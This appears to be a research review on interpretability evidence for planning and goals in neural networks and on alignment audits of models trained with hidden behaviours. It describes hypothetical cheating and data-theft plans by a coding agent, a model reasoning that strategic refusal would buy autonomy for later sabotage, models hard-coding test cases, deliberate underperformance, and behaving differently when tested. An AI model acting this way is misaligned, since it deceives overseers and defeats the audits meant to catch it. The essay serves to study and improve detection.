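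In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the couplet about the carrot to the instruction-tuned version of the same small model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features that pointed towards a future word. Suppressing these features also had to remove that word and change both the next token and a later token leading up to it. No feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the final step, so the model seems to have improvised.

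On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one problem, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After writing the name of the list, the model could either close the bracket or add a comma and a sorting rule. A feature for the later "1" was already active, and suppressing it made the model close the bracket. An edit that only made the program nonsensical could also meet the test's conditions, so Nainani and colleagues excluded nonsensical outputs. They also excluded cases where the future token had already appeared in the prompt.

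All these plans have a single target. Even when a model represents "rabbit" early, the plan consists of that word and some preparation for it, with no subgoals. Finding a planned rhyme therefore doesn't show that a method could recover a tree of subgoals. H-Probes looked for trees in a language model's reasoning, but the prompt supplied those trees. The best evidence for plans with several steps that the network has to work out itself comes from networks that play games.

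### Looking several moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one pass. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate. They asked whether the network represents the third of these moves, the checkmate, while choosing the first.

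They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then patched vectors from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

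One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Blocking just this link, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log-odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking all of the head's other links at once had a much smaller effect.

A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. The probe is bilinear, like an attention score, so its success doesn't show that a linear probe would be enough.

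These experiments followed a single line of play, which is a chain rather than a tree. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended them to longer lines and to positions with two good options. Probes and patching both found traces of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh. In 609 puzzles where the network gave two first moves roughly equal probability, damaging the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. This is what we'd expect if the network compared two branches of a small tree.

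But the effects depended heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. In some other types of puzzle, no single head mattered much. Cruz acknowledges that the results could reflect sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning. Neither study tested whether distances between vectors match distances in the tree of possible moves.

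A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output step to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen at each stage. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The future moves were still decodable, and interfering with them still lowered the probability of the correct first move.

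About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This is strong evidence that the preference had overridden the look-ahead. Rai and colleagues' bracket experiments showed the same kind of conflict in language models.

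### Routes on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained linear probes to predict from each square's activations which way the player and the boxes would later move. It also edited the activations to change the probes' predictions and checked whether the player's actions changed to match.

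Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes weren't needed. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In many of them, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. For example, high numbers at two squares in the "down" channel and at the next two in the "right" channel represent a route of four pushes.

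To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Blocking the 59 channels that store routes lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, and blocking the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Blocking 37 randomly chosen route channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels blocked doesn't fully explain the difference.

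They also edited the channels to make the player take a different action. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on the earlier linear probes. For edits to the player's route, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The linear probes had therefore found information that the network uses, but they showed less exactly how it stores the player's route.

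Because the routes are visible in single channels, the researchers could trace how the network's weights build them. The weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying these weights by 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 board.

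Of the planning studies, this one comes closest to explaining how a network arrives at its plan. It benefits from the network's memory having the same layout as the board, and a language model has no such grid for its plans. The routes are also ordered in time more than they are nested. For example, when two boxes have to cross the same square, separate channels store the second box's direction until the first has passed.

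### Linearly readable subgoals

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Google, December 2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues looked for subgoals directly. They trained transformers to predict the next action of agents that moved around a grid and visited coloured squares in a set order. The training data contained what the agents saw and did, but not which squares they were trying to reach.

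Linear probes could nevertheless read an agent's current subgoal from the residual stream, and their predictions became more certain as the agent's actions gave more evidence. To test whether such subgoals could control behaviour, the researchers trained a matrix U for each one while leaving the model unchanged. Adding Ue to the vector e at each step made the model act as if it were pursuing that subgoal. Switching matrices in the right order let the model complete longer tasks, with subgoals in orders that hadn't occurred in training.

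The best layer for reading a subgoal differed from the best layer for controlling it. Probes could read the subgoal from the middle of the model to its last layer, but the matrices used to control it worked best near the middle. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar difference for clause boundaries in BERT. Changing the subgoal in later layers may come too late because those layers have already begun to turn it into individual actions.

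Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a second network to generate the matrices and control when to switch between them. The network received no subgoal labels, but its matrices came to correspond to the subgoals. Training without labels matters because tree probes cannot detect plans that nobody has described in advance.

The evidence for a hierarchy is limited. The researchers trained each matrix to produce the right actions, so the matrix may have added a way of pursuing a subgoal instead of activating one the model already had. In the first experiment they also chose when to switch, so the success on new tasks doesn't show that the model represented later subgoals while pursuing the current one. The tasks have only two levels, basic movements and the sequence of subgoals they serve, and no subgoal contains another. The probes detect only the current subgoal, and the models were trained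 on navigation, not language.

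## What these methods can support in an audit of goals and plans

An audit here means an attempt to identify a model's goals from its internals. The planned rhymes were single targets, but in a larger plan some goals serve others, and putting the same goals in a different order can make a different plan.

### Means and ends

Suppose a coding agent has to pass an automatic test on a computer that also holds a confidential file. It might have a cheating plan, in which it copies the file to pass the test, perhaps because the file contains the answers. Or it might have a stealing plan, in which it passes the test to get the wider access it needs to copy the file. If the developers cancelled the test, an agent with the cheating plan would no longer have a reason to copy the file, but an agent with the stealing plan still would.

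A detector for "copy the file" and a detector for "pass the test" would both fire in either case. A distance probe does no better, because each plan is a tree with two nodes and one edge. If the end is the root and the means hangs from it, the readings compare as follows:

| Reading | Cheating plan | Stealing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | copy, pass | copy, pass |
| Tree distance between them | 1 | 1 |
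| Depth of "copy" | 1 | 0 |
| Depth of "pass" | 0 | 1 |
| Labelled relation | copy is a means to pass | pass is a means to copy |

A model could encode the relation between a means and its end by placing the vector for the means at a fixed offset m from the vector for the end. The "copy" vector minus the "pass" vector would then be m in the cheating plan and −m in the stealing plan. The structural probe squares the length of this difference, which gives ‖m‖² for both plans. The dot product with m keeps the sign, giving ‖m‖² for cheating and −‖m‖² for stealing. The Polar Probe uses a sign like this to find the head of a grammatical relation, but its direction comes from training on annotated sentences. To find m, an auditor would similarly need examples of plans whose purposes are already known.

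Those examples would have to separate purpose from order in time. A means normally comes before its end, so the cheating agent copies first and the stealing agent passes first. A probe that only detected which action came first would classify both correctly. The training set would need cases where one action comes before another without serving it, such as two unrelated chores on a list. H-Probes had a similar problem with position in the answer.

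An intervention can test the relation without labels. The auditor suppresses the model's representation of one aim and watches what happens to the other:

| Aim suppressed | Cheating plan | Stealing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the test | Copying stops | The agent seeks another way to copy |
| Copying the file | The agent seeks another way to pass | Work on the test stops |

If a model pursues one aim only as a means to another, removing the end should remove its reason for pursuing the means, but removing the means should leave the end in place. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce this asymmetry, though the edit still needs the usual ablation controls. If the model continues both activities after either edit, perhaps neither aim serves the other.

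The distinction matters even when a model behaves well. In a transcript on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, a model that described itself as designed to sabotage the company received a request to deploy another model without authorization. It reasoned that, if the request was a test, refusing would build trust and bring more autonomy for later sabotage. It then checked the policy cited in the request, found that the policy didn't exist, and refused. An honest model might have refused in the same words. The auditors could read in the model's written reasoning how it expected refusal to help it commit sabotage later. A list of active features for "security policy", "test" and "sabotage" would not have shown how the model connected them.

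### A language model navigating a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for goals and plans in GPT-OSS-20B. Each board was a square grid, 7 to 15 squares a side, with walls and a marked goal. The model received the board as text and moved one square at a time towards the goal. It chose fewer optimal moves on larger boards and on boards with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a board made no significant difference.

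One of their behavioural tests resembles the intervention on means and ends. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. So the model mostly treated the key as a means, but kept some bias towards keys. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

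Arghal and colleagues didn't test whether the activations contained this relation, because their probes used boards with a single goal and no key. The map probe took the model's activation and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the board. A small neural network was right about 70 per cent of the time and did best on 11 by 11 boards, at 75.7 per cent. A linear probe reached 39.1 per cent on those boards. They conclude that the model encodes its environment non-linearly.

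The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. For each type of square, the linear probe computes a score w·h + ax + by + c, where h is the activation and x and y are the coordinates. On any one board h is constant, so each score varies linearly with x and y, and the probe predicts the type with the highest score. It can therefore divide the board into at most five convex regions, one for each type. It can't reproduce walls scattered among open squares, even if the model stores the contents of every square along a separate direction. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each square, as researchers did for the Othello model.

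The neural network probe found 83 to 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on board size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as goals. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest boards. The researchers interpret the extra labels as uncertainty in the model. Some of them probably come from the probe's training, in which the researchers repeated the rarer types of square until all types were equally common. This encourages a probe to predict "goal" too often.

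The probe's success is also weak evidence of what the model was trying to do. The prompt marks the goal square, so the probe may have recovered the position of a symbol rather than the model's aim. The researchers could have distinguished the two by keeping the board fixed and telling the model to go to a different square.

On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that weren't optimal on the real board were optimal on the decoded map. This would fit a model that pursues its goal using a faulty map. But the figure needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves often shorten the route on an open board, so a random move would frequently be optimal on the decoded map too.

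For plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once from three token positions. They counted a prediction as correct up to move N only if all of the first N moves were right.

| Moves that must all be right | Before reasoning (%) | After reasoning (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 66.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 7.3 | lower than before reasoning | 0.1 |
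| 6 | 5.0 | lower than before reasoning | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3.8 | lower than before reasoning | 0.006 |

After the model had reasoned, the next move was easier to decode, but long sequences of moves were harder. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning may therefore replace information about the whole board with information about the next move.

Random guessing is too easy a baseline for the longer sequences, because routes often continue in a straight line. Suppose each move repeated the previous one 65 per cent of the time. A decoder that got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time, and always predicted that the model would repeat it, would get five moves right 0.415 × 0.65⁴ of the time, or 7.4 per cent. The actual decoder scored about the same. It predicted all ten moves at once so that later predictions couldn't build on earlier ones, but every prediction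 could still use the same information about the first move. The result is therefore good evidence that the activations contain the next move, but much weaker evidence that they contain a route.

The study also did not show that the model uses the information the probes decoded. It patched in activations from a board where the agent or goal had been moved. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. Patching changed the model's choices only when it replaced every layer at once, either at the board's tokens or at the last token before the move. Replacing every layer at the board's tokens is much like giving the model a different board. Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments showed the same mismatch between probing and patching results.

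### The topic of the next paragraph

Outside games, an auditor would like to know where a longer text is heading. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode whole paragraphs before Llama-3.2-3B wrote them. They recorded the residual stream at the paragraph break and used two methods:

- A linear map converted the activations into a vector from a text autoencoder, a separate network that turns text into a vector and back. The autoencoder's decoder then wrote out a paragraph.
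- A transplant put the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let the copy continue writing.

Each result was compared with the real paragraph by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. The linear map scored 0.55, the transplant 0.43, and a model with a blank prompt 0.20. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, so the activations are about as useful as those five tokens for predicting the paragraph.

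Topics were much easier to recover than details. The linear map produced a paragraph in the same or a related field 76 per cent of the time, but the details matched to a moderate degree only 3 per cent of the time. The transplant did better on details, at 15 per cent, but only 43 per cent of its paragraphs had a related topic. When the model wrote the paragraph again with the full context, the topic matched 99 per cent of the time and the details 79 per cent.

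The researchers also tried to decode an outline of the entire answer before the model began writing. The subject matched at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, but only 24 per cent shared even minimal details. Most of that success could come from the prompts, which gave a title and a list of topics to cover. In Gemma-2-9B, the transplant revealed little about the next paragraph until the paragraph break. Similarity to the next paragraph's topic was 0.12 just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. An outline stored well in advance might have appeared before the break, but it could also have been at positions the researchers didn't examine.

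Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about text the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition requires the representation to cause the later text. The transplant shows that the activations are enough to make a blank copy start writing on a topic. In the original run, however, the model can also attend to the prompt, and the researchers do not establish how much it relies on the paragraph break. Even with a perfect result, the auditor would learn the paragraph's topic, such as file permissions, but not its purpose.

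### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers test whether auditors can find a model's hidden goal by training models to have one and conceal it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting its reward and asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. An exercise like this can't separate the contributions of different tools very well, because people who have learned the answer can't repeat it. Some techniques used in the exercise needed no access to the model's internals. One had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

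Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents that could repeat an audit many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then tested that hypothesis.

Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent to compare tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or attempts to make users emotionally attached. The models learned these behaviours from example conversations or from documents describing them, and were then trained not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

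With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model generated many varied prompts:

| Tool added to chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text without a chat format | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Continuing a reply whose opening words the auditor supplied | 51.6 |
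| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3 |

White-box tools, which read or change activations, raised average success on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Honesty steering hurt performance because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

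Sparse autoencoders were useful in one case. On an easy model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 by showing it features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed. On a model that cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the test cases, the autoencoder found a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The feature indicated only the topic, so the agent still had to work out what the model was doing.

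Another behaviour combined a condition with a response. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped to find this behaviour, but having the model write user messages helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This is one behaviour out of 14, but a list of topics would be least informative for behaviours of this kind.

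Other comparisons are more favourable to white-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained model beat every earlier interpretability method on three tasks involving models that keep secrets, in one case by 59 to 52 per cent. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. The secrets were single facts, such as the user's gender.

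*Pando* (2026) explains why such comparisons can mislead. If a model's answers already reveal the behaviour, a white-box tool may appear to help only because it prompts the model to say more. *Pando* therefore varies whether models explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gives black-box and white-box auditors the same questions and answers. With faithful explanations, black-box prompting did at least as well as any white-box method. White-box methods helped only when they isolated features that the decision depended on. This result favours causal evidence over a list of all active features.

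*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similar variation for planted biases. All three white-box methods helped find racial biases, but steering lowered the recovery score for age biases by 0.21. Black-box audits tended to succeed more often on models that stated their bias in words more often (a correlation of 0.79), so white-box methods were most needed for models that rarely stated it.

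These audits tested whether the auditor could name a behaviour, a secret or a bias, which an auditor can do without finding how the model's goals are structured. A report that "it wants to copy the file and pass the test" would have fit both plans in the example equally well. To test for structure, researchers could train pairs of models with the same two aims in opposite orders, and score auditors only on whether they identify the order. An auditor who could name both aims but not their order would then score no better than chance. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, so planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find.

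### What laboratories and evaluators conclude

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in the models covered. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic claims no more than "unlikely" from any one of these four arguments, so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. That works best if the arguments could fail for different reasons. A model that recognized tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the assessment and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

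In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation organization METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their judgement covers all the evidence, of which interpretability is one part. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

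Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 does try to connect an internal state to an action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak, or the model represents the situation as a test without any link to what it does. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings link that representation to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5.

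This scale distinguishes whether a state is present from what role it plays, which a plain probe score doesn't. But a judge's finding that a state shaped a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment in which removing the state changes the choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Such an estimate matters because a model that behaves better when it notices a test needs a different response from one whose behaviour stays the same.

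Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

### What a positive and a negative reading license

A positive reading from a probe or feature detector supports the claim that the activations contain information about a topic. That information may come from the prompt, as the goal square did in the grid model. The reading is still a useful lead, and the successful audits mostly followed it up by questioning the model about the topic. To claim that the model pursues an aim, the auditor must also change the aim's representation and see the behaviour change as predicted. Claiming that one aim serves another requires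 either the asymmetry from the table of suppressed aims or a probe for the direction of that relationship that has passed a test on plans with known purposes.

A negative result supports a weaker conclusion than a positive one. It applies only to the layers, positions and prompts the auditor examined, and to the description of the aim that the probe learned. These methods can also miss an aim the model has because of feature absorption or a non-linear code.

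AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much reassurance a failed search provides. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a search that never raises a false alarm. Audits of the easiest models succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on average, so finding nothing would lower that probability to 11 per cent. Audits of the hardest models succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time, so finding nothing would lower it only to 16 per cent. These rates measure how often audits named a hidden behaviour. No comparable rate exists for finding which of two aims serves the other, so an auditor can't yet calculate how much reassurance to take from failing to find that relation.
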